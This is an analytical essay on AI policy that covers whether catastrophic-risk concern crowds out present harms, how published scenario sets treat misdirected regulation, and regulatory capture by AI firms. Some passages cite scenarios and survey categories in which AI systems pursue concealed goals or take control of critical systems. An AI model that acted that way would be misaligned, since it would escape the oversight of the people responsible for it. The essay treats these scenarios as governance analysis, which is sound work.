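After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, only the 0.18 in the first study was statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to the one diversion would predict. The fall of 0.42 in the second study narrowly missed significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against the usual cut-off of 0.05), and the larger third study didn't reproduce it. Participants in all the groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

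This is decent evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and direct it at whichever AI risk they last read about. But reading a few headlines in one survey is little exposure compared with years of news coverage. Participants also rated each risk on its own scale, so they could rate both highly, whereas a legislative committee with 40 hours for hearings has to divide that time between them.

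In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as showing that the distraction claim is untrue. That conclusion is too strong, because the claim is partly about institutions.

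There is also some evidence that present harms move the public more than the risk of extinction does. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reviewed earlier research. It concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. If so, politicians who follow public concern will probably write laws mostly about present harms, whatever technology executives say.

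### What legislatures and agencies work on

US state legislatures have done roughly that. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) classified 210 state bills from 2025 that affected industry. Frontier models made up 2.9% of the classification and AI safety another 5.4%, compared with 11.7% for high-risk automated decisions and 9.6% for employment.

Chatbots were the main topic of state AI legislation in 2026. By 1 July, states had enacted 109 AI laws, 14 of them on companion chatbots, according to Babwah Brennen's count. At least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois was close to enacting a full frontier safety law, though Connecticut adopted protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

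These figures understate the reach of frontier rules. Very few companies build frontier models, and a law in one large state can change how they behave everywhere. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that OpenAI supported the Illinois bill on the grounds that a few large states could set a national standard in practice. We can't tell from a count of laws whether fourteen chatbot laws achieve more or less than one frontier law.

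The decline of anti-discrimination law gives the diversion claim only superficial support. Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, with Colorado's law much weakened, while frontier laws were slowly spreading. If concern about catastrophe had crowded out present harms, other laws on present harms should have suffered too, but those on chatbots and consumer protection multiplied. Babwah Brennen suggests instead that federal pressure may have steered states towards the topics that the executive order had marked as safe.

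Federal documents give a different picture from state bills. Hung and colleagues' collection of 684 federal documents uses the same list of 24 risks as the expert survey, so the two can be compared directly. The table shows the five risks the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030 | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
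| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| Competitive dynamics (AI races) | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| False information | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

By comparison, 87 documents mention unfair discrimination, 37 of them in detail. So the complaint that officials write about bias and ignore catastrophic misuse is false at the federal level. It is fairer for loss of control, since only 38 documents mention AI systems that pursue their own goals, ten of them in detail. The most neglected risk in the table is the concentration of power, which isn't clearly either camp's concern.

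Hung and colleagues counted a major executive action the same as a narrow proposal, so these numbers are a poor measure of effort. Staff hours and budgets by type of risk would measure it better. New York's new enforcement unit for its frontier law and the Federal Trade Commission's letters to websites show that agencies are active on both sides, but not how much effort goes to each.

Both camps could be right that governments neglect the risks they care about. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws and other governance instruments on how well they covered 29 types of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for enforceable provisions. The average score was 0.64, and scores for economic and societal risks were especially low. These are one person's scores, but they are consistent with *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), which found that the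 reports of 18 state AI committees emphasised AI's benefits more than its risks and treated the risks briefly. If that is typical, officials' enthusiasm for AI may hinder both camps more than the camps hinder each other.

### Where the priorities overlap

Price thinks that responsible regulation has to deal with both present and catastrophic risks, partly because decisions made now limit the choices available later. Saeri and colleagues add that the same model can help someone carry out a cyberattack, spread disinformation or develop a weapon, so a safeguard built into the model may reduce several risks at once. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways in which existing AI could worsen existential risks from other sources. These effects are plausible but haven't been measured. If they are real, some rules on present-day AI also protect against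 catastrophe.

Some regulatory powers serve both priorities. If evaluators have a legal right to test a model, one team can look for racial bias and another for dangerous knowledge of virology. Incident reporting can too, but only if the statute defines an incident broadly enough, and New York's frontier law does not.

Other powers serve only one priority. A bias audit of hiring software provides no information about pathogens. A 48-hour deadline for removing images doesn't stop anyone from stealing a frontier model, and better security against theft doesn't help a rejected job applicant. The priorities can also conflict. If a government allowed only a few vetted companies to build powerful models, it might reduce the risk from weapons but increase the concentration of power, which the expert panel considered almost as severe.

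Even where the powers needed to address different risks overlap, a regulator still has to choose how to use its staff. An evaluator who spends a month testing for bias can't use that month for testing for virology capabilities.

### Stating the ranking first

Anyone writing a scenario about misdirected governance should state their ranking of harms before calling a target wrong, and they can't just borrow that ranking from experts. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to pick three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities of catastrophe than the panel did, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although they set the threshold at 800 million deaths rather than one million.

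A useful ranking includes a time horizon, rough probabilities and an estimate of how much harm a rule could prevent. The largest risk isn't always the best target. In the expert survey, respondents thought power centralisation was more likely to cause a catastrophe than competitive dynamics, but they expected pragmatic measures to reduce the chance by about 7 percentage points for power centralisation and 10 for competitive dynamics.

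For example, a scenario writer might assume that AI-assisted weapons have a 10% chance of killing a million people by 2035, and that a competent regulator could halve that chance. Neglecting the weapons then means 50,000 more expected deaths. A reader who puts the chance at 0.1% would expect only 500 more, and may reasonably think that the regulator was right to concentrate on hiring software. If the writer adds that the hiring audits changed nobody's chances of getting a job, the reader and the writer can agree that the regulator is misdirected.

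## How published AI scenarios represent governance

If planners overlook misdirected regulation, it is probably missing from the scenario sets that governments and research groups have published. Five prominent sets allow a rough test.

Two of the scenario sets come from the UK's Government Office for Science. Officials wrote *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in time for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published it in April 2025. An updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), followed in June 2026. Departments across the British government use these scenarios to test their policies.

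In October 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, built a two-day meeting of its Global Strategy Group around a set of scenarios (OECD, 2024). The OECD's expert group on AI futures had supplied much of the material after sorting through more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policy priorities (OECD, 2025).

The Centre for Future Generations turned its nine yes-or-no factors into five scenarios with two endings each. They appear in a paper, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), and on the web as *The future of AI*. The last of the five sets of scenarios is in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments intervene.

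Two other works are useful for comparison, although neither is a formal scenario set. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked 29 European experts how probable and how desirable various developments in AI policy were. *Brussels 2031* is a satire published on Tim Hwang's website. It is undated but must be from 2025 or 2026, because it covers the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in 2025.

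| Work | What varies | Governance scale | Strong but misdirected regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2025 | Capability, access, safety, use, global cooperation | Global cooperation only | No place on the axes |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Capability, distribution, security, adoption, labour displacement, global cooperation | Global cooperation only | No place on the axes; hints in two stories |
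| OECD, 2024 | Safety and responsibility; inclusion and access | Both axes, as priorities of global governance | Partly, in two of the four cells |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | Pace of progress; centralisation of development | None on the two axes; one yes-or-no factor behind them, a multilateral safety agreement | In several stories, but not on the axes |
| Barnett and Scher, 2025 | How governments respond to advanced AI | No scale, but the four responses differ in strength | Partly, in the US National Project |
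| Ojanen and colleagues, 2025 (survey) | Statements about future AI policy | Several statements | One statement, on companies leaving Europe |
| *Brussels 2031* (satire) | Nothing; there is one timeline | Pages of rules | Throughout |

None of the five formal scenario sets has separate scales for what regulators aim at and how much power they have, but three include some version of strong, misdirected governance.

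### How the UK method leaves it out

For the original UK set, officials consulted more than 70 experts and chose five critical uncertainties. They drew each as an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations of extremes. They compared every outcome with every other and discarded the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. The experts voted on those 13, and the five they judged most diverse and informative became the scenarios.

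In 2026 the officials reviewed the five uncertainties and kept them with small changes. The main change was to split labour displacement from adoption, because the old uncertainty had mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on each of the six uncertainties.

Misdirected regulation was already missing from the 32 combinations before they were reduced to five, because none of the uncertainties measures what a regulator enforces in its own country. The closest is global cooperation. In the 2026 set, a score of 1 means rivalry, fragmentation and conflict, and a score of 5 means that nations still compete but agree on shared standards for governing AI. The content of the standards doesn't affect the score, so a world in which every country adopted the same useless safety test would get a 5.

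The 2026 stories encourage readers to assume that shared standards are good ones, because strong international rules appear only in a scenario where they work. That scenario, Augmented Growth, is the only one that scores 5 for cooperation, and it also has the highest score for security. Its shared standards generally keep AI systems safe, and its main governance problem is that nobody can be sure who is complying.

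The officials also assumed that more capable AI would usually mean wider adoption. They admit in their list of limitations that regulatory or other barriers could keep adoption low even if capability is high. None of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with prohibitive rules, though such a world would be a natural setting for a precautionary freeze.

The narratives do contain a few hints of misdirected governance. In Slow Burn, businesses give AI systems little autonomy, partly because of legal constraints, though the story leaves open whether this caution is wise. In Open Frontier, Western rules have little influence over the Chinese systems that much of the world has adopted.

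### Why leaving policy out is reasonable

Both UK sets of scenarios exclude any new intervention by the UK government, an approach the Government Office for Science calls "policy off". But it says it would be implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030.

The convention of leaving policy out makes sense when planners use scenarios to stress-test a proposed policy. For example, a department considering a licence for frontier developers might want to know what would happen if freely downloadable models nearly caught up with the best commercial ones. If the scenario already included a successful licensing scheme, the department would be testing its plan in a world where the plan had worked. Leaving policy out also allows departments with very different plans to use the same scenarios.

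A department can use the scenarios to discover that its policy has the wrong target. If it tested a bias-audit law in the 2026 scenario Take-Off, where AI systems with concealed goals have gained control over critical systems, it would see that the law did nothing about the main problem. But because this kind of test treats the policy as fixed, it is less likely to reveal that a regulator's priorities might drift over several years, or that large companies might gradually rewrite the rules in their favour.

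The convention also covers only the UK government, so European or American regulation counts as an external event, like the release of a new Chinese model. The 2026 scenarios do describe the US government using policy levers to control its leading AI companies. The officials could therefore have kept to their convention and still written a scenario in which the EU strictly enforces a badly chosen rule that British exporters have to follow.

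### Partial exceptions

Among published scenarios, the OECD's grid comes closest to rating futures by what governance aims at. It sorts them by how far global governance prioritises safety and responsibility on one axis, and inclusion and access on the other. Governance achieves both in the best case and neither in the worst, and in the remaining two cases it pursues one at the expense of the other. A strict licensing regime that made AI safe but kept it out of poorer countries' reach would fit one of these two.

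However, the grid does not measure regulators' capacity. If two worlds both achieve neither goal, they share a cell, even if one has weak regulators and the other has powerful regulators focused on protecting domestic companies. The grid also treats safety as a single aim, so a government that audited every hiring tool but ignored engineered pathogens could still appear to prioritise safety.

The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios have even less about regulation in their formal structure. Their only governance factor is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have a binding agreement that restricts AI models above some threshold of computing power, risk or capability. An agreement with a badly chosen threshold would still count as a yes.

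The Centre's stories are much better on this point. In the scenario Big AI, executives of leading US companies urge the president to restrict powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The administration does so despite accusations of regulatory capture. In one of the two endings, five American companies become so dominant that those still operating in Europe can pressure the EU by hinting that they might leave. Another ending, Multipolar World, contains a precautionary freeze. The US and China have agreed to pause some military AI programmes, but inspectors struggle to tell ordinary commercial use from secret training. Governments respond with sweeping restrictions on commercial AI, which halt its economic benefits.

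The clearest case is the ending Unstable Pause. An AI company warns that people could lose control of a powerful system during training, and asks for a ban that covers models used only in-house. The US and China instead ban the public release of more capable models and let their companies keep developing them internally. Compliance is easy to verify, and the ban holds for about two years. Meanwhile, AI research inside the companies accelerates, and safety researchers elsewhere can't study the systems they are trying to make safe. The Centre presents this ending mainly as a story about great-power rivalry, but it also illustrates how an effective rule can cover the wrong activity.

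Barnett and Scher describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the one they favour, countries build an "Off Switch", the means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and eventually use it. In the US National Project, the US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Under Light-Touch, governments mostly leave private developers alone. Under Threat of Sabotage, rival states hold back one another's progress by threatening to disrupt it.

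Barnett and Scher rate the US National Project as low-risk for misuse, because the government would keep dangerous systems away from terrorists. They rate it as high-risk for loss of control, war and "bad lock-in", such as a permanent authoritarian regime. By their ratings, then, it is strong but misdirected governance, although they describe a development programme rather than a regulator. They acknowledge that the option they prefer, a halt, would delay AI's benefits and that someone could abuse an Off Switch for authoritarian ends, though they think careful design and enforcement by several countries could reduce that risk. None of the four scenarios centres on private companies under a powerful domestic regulator that enforces the wrong rules.

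### Full compliance in "Brussels 2031"

*Brussels 2031* is almost entirely about misdirected regulation. It begins with a lightly embellished history of the EU's AI rules, continues with invented events up to 2031 and ends with an epilogue set in 2034. By then compliance with the EU's rules is 100%, partly because few companies still have to comply. Europe has 700 strategy documents and eleven working data centres. Its best laboratory has moved its training to Montreal, and its last commercial machine-learning team, eleven people in Eindhoven, has retrained as auditors. Foreign developers sell Europeans a deliberately outdated version of their models, and regulators use Swiss SIM cards to get the current one.

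The scenario includes several patterns of misdirected governance. Only the regulated companies' trade associations have enough staff to answer all 47 questions in a public consultation, which gives them an advantage in shaping the rules. Europe's most valuable AI start-up fills in compliance forms about models that other companies trained.

The satire's stated assumption is that there is "no crisis, no villain, and no malice", and that existing procedures simply continue. This is a useful premise, because it shows how regulation could go wrong while every official does their job properly. But the story also needs some unstated assumptions:

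- Regulation is the main reason why Europe has so few data centres and AI developers. Expensive electricity and scarce investment are at least plausible alternatives.
- Nobody corrects the course for almost a decade. In reality, EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, although the satire treats simplification packages as yet more paperwork.
- AI development elsewhere goes well enough for Europeans to envy it. The Americans have breakthroughs, breakdowns and lawsuits, but no catastrophe that reaches Europe.

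If a catastrophe happened outside the EU, the scenario's lesson would change, though not obviously in the EU's favour, because its rules would have had little influence on the developers responsible.

### Possible reasons for the gap

The policy-off convention can partly explain the two UK scenario sets, but not the others. The Centre for Future Generations and MIRI both include extensive government action in their scenarios.

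Planners may also leave out governance capacity and aim to limit the number of axes. Adding both to the six uncertainties in the 2026 UK set would raise the number of combinations of extremes from 64 to 256, which planners have good reason to resist. But the Centre for Future Generations began with a long list of candidate factors, where one more would have added little work. None of the candidates it describes measures what a domestic regulator enforces, so the omission came before the Centre had to limit its axes. The closest candidate is the result of the 2024 US presidential election, which the Centre expected to shape regulation, among other things.

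The scenario writers' sympathies may also matter. Barnett and Scher endorse a halt and call their other three scenarios reckless and dangerous. The Centre thinks effective AI governance probably requires a global framework. It kept people with direct industry affiliations off its expert panel to protect the panel's independence. That was a sensible precaution, but those people may be the most likely to complain about badly aimed rules.

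The survey by Ojanen and colleagues had a similar imbalance. Only two of the 22 respondents in the first round came from industry, and one of the 19 in the second. The experts ranked regulation's possible threat to innovation last among the key issues. Ojanen and colleagues suggest this may reflect who was on the panel. 19% of the experts thought it likely that the EU's approach would hinder innovation and drive companies, investors and skilled workers elsewhere, while 46% thought it unlikely.

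Still, people who want strong regulation have good reason to worry about it going wrong. Sympathy for regulation didn't stop the Centre's researchers from including accusations of regulatory capture in their own scenario.

Finally, it is hard to agree on what regulators should aim at. In the same survey, 84% of the experts rated resources for enforcement as somewhat or very important for keeping the EU's AI rules up to date, but they were divided on whether international cooperation should focus mainly on the safety of frontier models. People can evidently agree that regulators need more resources while disagreeing about their aims. The UK's officials want the whole government to share one set of scenarios, and a scale for aim would force them to label one end right and the other wrong. The OECD could use two aims as axes because hardly anyone objects to safety or inclusion. Barnett and Scher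 could rank the risks because they were writing for a single team with firm views.

With only five sets of scenarios, weighing these reasons involves some guesswork. Disagreement about the aim of governance probably explains more of the gap in the official scenarios, while the authors' sympathies probably explain more of it in MIRI's.

### Whether "neglect" is the right word

Critics of regulation could reasonably find the charge of neglect strange, because misdirected regulation is a constant topic of political argument. The Trump administration has campaigned against "onerous" state AI laws, and Masnick attacked Minnesota's ban on nudification technology as overbroad. The satire *Brussels 2031* summarizes the 2024 Draghi report as a very long warning that Europe was drowning in paperwork.

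So the claim of neglect is true only in a narrow sense. Formal scenario sets rarely vary the aim of regulation independently of its strength, though some of their stories vividly describe the results of strong but misdirected regulation. This conclusion also rests on a small sample of five sets from four organisations, chosen for their prominence.

The narrow form still matters because the critics' accounts don't fill the gap. Schiff's typology separates the strength of enforcement from the breadth of concerns, but it describes types of governance rather than particular futures. *Brussels 2031* does describe a future, and it charts Europe's growing number of AI rules against its computing power. But it has no alternative ending in which the EU enforces a few well-chosen rules on frontier developers and keeps its laboratories. The satire therefore uses the same single scale from weak to strong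 regulation as the optimists do, but puts the good outcome at the opposite end. A minister who read it alongside the UK's Augmented Growth scenario would get contradictory answers about how much to regulate and little help in deciding what to regulate.

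## Rules shaped by incumbent companies

A strong regulator can pursue the wrong aim because the companies it regulates chose that aim. This problem is called regulatory capture, and the most influential account of it is *The theory of economic regulation* by the economist George Stigler (1971). Stigler never used the phrase in that paper, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

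Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit, contrary to the common view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. An industry might ask the state for cash, restrictions on substitute products or help fixing prices, but he expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over the entry of new competitors. Cash is less attractive because newcomers would claim a share of it. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines and had not allowed a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

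An essay in ProMarket on the article's fiftieth anniversary says that Stigler overclaimed. Some of his own data also show that regulation doesn't always favour the biggest companies, even when the industry as a whole benefits. When the US government restricted oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. Stigler attributed this to small firms having more influence in politics than in the market.

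### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly. An industry captures regulation when it intentionally acts to direct the rules, repeatedly or consistently, away from the public interest and towards its own. Profiting from a rule isn't enough to show capture, since the profit may be a side effect or a coincidence.

Lobbying alone does not amount to regulatory capture. Suppose an AI developer lobbies for a law that requires strong security against the theft of frontier models. If the law makes theft much less likely at a reasonable cost, the developer's interest coincides with the public's, and there is no capture even if its lobbyists drafted the text. There is also no capture if the developer lobbies for a bad law and loses.

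This definition requires some account of the public interest, so anyone who calls a rule captured has to say how they rank harms, as does anyone who calls a rule misdirected. Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring proof of intent will miss some real cases of capture, but they think false diagnoses are currently more common.

They also distinguish two forms of capture that have nearly opposite results. In corrosive capture, companies weaken the rules or their enforcement. In entry-barrier capture, which was Stigler's main concern, established companies use the rules to keep rivals out.

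Corrosive capture of AI regulation would produce weak governance, which a scale from weak to strong already covers. Entry-barrier capture requires a capable regulator, because a licensing rule keeps competitors out only if the regulator enforces it. So of the two, only entry-barrier capture leads to strong but misdirected governance.

The AI industry seems prone to either form. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast innovation, companies' superior information and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely.

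### What researchers have documented so far

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about industry influence in the United States. The experts were congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

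Most of the experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two were doubtful. One said that developers weren't yet trying to build barriers because they had not successfully commercialised their products. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter in a business with "billion-dollar training runs". The third, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to adopt the same practices.

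Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting most often as a channel of influence, in 15 interviews, followed by direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10.

Agenda-setting can change what regulators focus on without weakening the regulators. For example, an AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics when it is a tiny part of the problem. An expert at a European think tank worried that companies would move legal duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that use them. A regulator could enforce such duties vigorously without reaching the developers, which would be corrosive capture for the developers and strong but misdirected governance for everyone else.

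In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, political donations and the revolving door between government and industry, then looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection shared among researchers, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU AI Act.

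They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common groups of mechanisms were influencing public debate and knowledge, and evading existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The most frequent justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

The counts depend heavily on which articles were chosen and on the judgement of the team members who read them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample. Two team members read each article independently, and their lists of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 articles and did not overlap at all for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

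Birhane and colleagues also use "capture" much more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. A company can ignore copyright law or exaggerate what its product can do without influencing any rule. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. They still call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which a count of news reports cannot support.

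Both studies mostly document pressure towards weaker rules. But the interviews took place in early 2024 and the latest articles date from March 2025, before any of the US frontier laws took effect. There were few strict AI rules that established companies could use against their rivals, so the studies provide little evidence about whether companies will use such rules this way later.

### Compliance costs as a barrier

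Even a well-meant rule can favour large companies if complying with it costs every company about the same. Suppose a safety rule costs each developer $5 million a year, whatever its size, and each developer's profit was 8% of revenue before the rule.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | Profit margin afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | −2% |
| $500 million | 1% | 7% |
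| $10 billion | 0.05% | 7.95% |

The smallest developer now loses money, while the largest is barely affected. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made a similar point to Congress about social media rules in 2018. As the libertarian magazine Reason noted, he said that a larger company "inherently just has the resources" to comply, and that a smaller one might struggle.

The largest developer could still lose money from the rule. If one rival with $50 million in revenue closes and all its customers move to the large developer, the extra profit at an 8% margin is $4 million, which is less than the large developer's own compliance cost of $5 million. If two such rivals close, the large developer gains $3 million after that cost. A large company therefore has a reason to seek the rule if it expects the rule to close several small competitors, or one that would have grown into a big one.

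Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports similar effects elsewhere. The economist Sam Peltzman believes that large firms can afford US drug approval much more easily than smaller ones, and that the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market. He accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

A revenue threshold can limit the problem. If the rule applies only above $500 million, the cost never exceeds 1% of revenue for any company it covers. The threshold does slightly penalize growth, because a developer with an 8% margin that crosses it would have to reach about $563 million in revenue before its profit recovered.

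The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois use this threshold for their most demanding duties, such as the safety framework and, in Illinois, the yearly audit. Smaller frontier developers still have the lighter duties, such as transparency and incident reports. The threshold doesn't cap the cost of these, but they should be much cheaper.

This is the opposite of what an established company would want from an entry barrier. It resembles the oil quotas, which favoured small refineries, more than the closed airline market. Anyone who can afford a billion-dollar training run can also afford $5 million for compliance, 0.5% of that sum.

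Fixed costs would matter more if legislators extended the rules to companies that adapt or sell cheaper models. A licensing requirement would be a more serious barrier, because a regulator could refuse a licence even to a well-funded newcomer.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the November 2026 US midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

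The money came from two networks with opposing aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

The most expensive contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also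 lost.

In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) combined spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries, with crypto accounting for about two-thirds of the total. The side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by 4 November. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) warns that the industries' overall success rates are misleading, because super PACs also spend on races that their favoured candidates are certain to win. The main crypto network claimed victory in 86 of 93 races but won only ten of the 18 competitive ones.

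These defeats make it harder to argue that AI companies can buy control of Congress, but their spending could still influence legislators. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), one aim of the spending was to punish legislators who push for state AI rules. If it frightens other legislators into dropping their bills, that effect won't appear in election results.

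Leading the Future's programme would be corrosive capture if it succeeded and harmed the public. Carpenter and Moss describe how federal officials under President George W. Bush deregulated by using national rules to override stricter state ones. Entry-barrier capture is more plausible in the case of Public First, because stronger safeguards could burden Anthropic's smaller rivals. But the safeguards would also burden Anthropic, and a company that sincerely believed its own safety warnings would likely support them. Anthropic's motive can't be inferred from the spending alone.

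### Shared limits and the charge of a cartel

In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. All three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*.

In September Amodei went further and called for developers to slow down, and Altman backed the call. Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver, which would let competitors coordinate without breaking competition law (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already backed a narrower exemption for sharing information about threats (Mills, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

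Critics quickly compared the idea to a cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, said the AI giants wanted "cartel-like policy" (Information Age, *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says*, 2026). An antitrust suit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of having already agreed to slow down, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

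The critics are right that the companies could profit from a joint slowdown even if it didn't improve safety. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on a new model, mainly to avoid losing customers to each other. If both skip a year, each saves $10 billion and keeps its customers, who go on paying for last year's model.

The companies reply that their purpose is safety and that they want the government's permission first. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators. Their best argument is that a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival, so the leaders have to slow down together. But asking openly for permission is weaker evidence of good faith than it seems. In Stigler's theory, an industry wants the state's open help in restricting competition because the state can enforce the restriction.

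The effect on rivals would depend on what the agreement limited. A cap on how capable any model could be would hold the leaders back while others caught up, so companies trying to protect their lead would have little reason to want one. Requiring developers to get the existing members' approval before training a large model would be a classic entry barrier. A safety agreement also has no need to cover prices or customers, so any discussion of those would be a bad sign.

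In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubts that a cartel will form, because Zuckerberg wants no part of one and technology executives are fiercely competitive. If that is true, a voluntary safety agreement will probably fail for the same reasons. Its supporters would then need the government to bind the companies that refuse to join. This could make the agreement effective, but it would also make any entry barrier in it much harder to escape.

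### Accusations of capture as a lobbying tool

Companies can also allege capture to defeat a rule they dislike. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations, including those the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made in evidence to the British House of Lords in 2023. Its founders are the two investors who later gave $50 million between them to Leading the Future. Wei and colleagues also cite Adler's study of how talk of capture helped legitimise the deregulation of Boston's taxi and ride-hailing industry.

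Carpenter and Moss similarly complain that scholars who claim capture often demand that the rule or agency be abolished, even though most capture is probably mild enough that the public is better off with the captured rule than with none. Abolishing such a rule might mainly benefit the companies it restrains.

An accusation of regulatory capture can be right even if the accuser stands to gain from it, and Zuckerberg's remark about small companies is true no matter who repeats it. Industries other than AI could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, health care providers, media companies and others. A regulator that protected these groups from competition would be strong but misdirected, and would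 harm AI developers as well as others.

### Three questions to ask about a rule

Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof requires an account of the public interest that others could challenge, a shift in policy away from that interest, and industry action that plausibly caused part of the shift. An observer assessing a particular AI rule can start by asking who requested it, who gains from it and what the rule would have been otherwise.

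| | New York's RAISE Act | Antitrust waiver for joint limits | National rulebook overriding state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it? | State legislators, including Bores | Amodei | Leading the Future, among others |
| Who gains? | The public, if it reduces risk; developers under $500 million avoid its heaviest duties | The public, if it reduces risk; leading developers save money | Developers that now face several states' rules |
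| What would happen otherwise? | The legislature's first, broader version might have become law | Each developer decides alone whether to slow down | States keep their own laws |

The answer to one question is rarely enough to establish capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. He predicted that it would come to share the railways' view and protect them from harsher laws. Scholars have often quoted his letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one interested person expected it.

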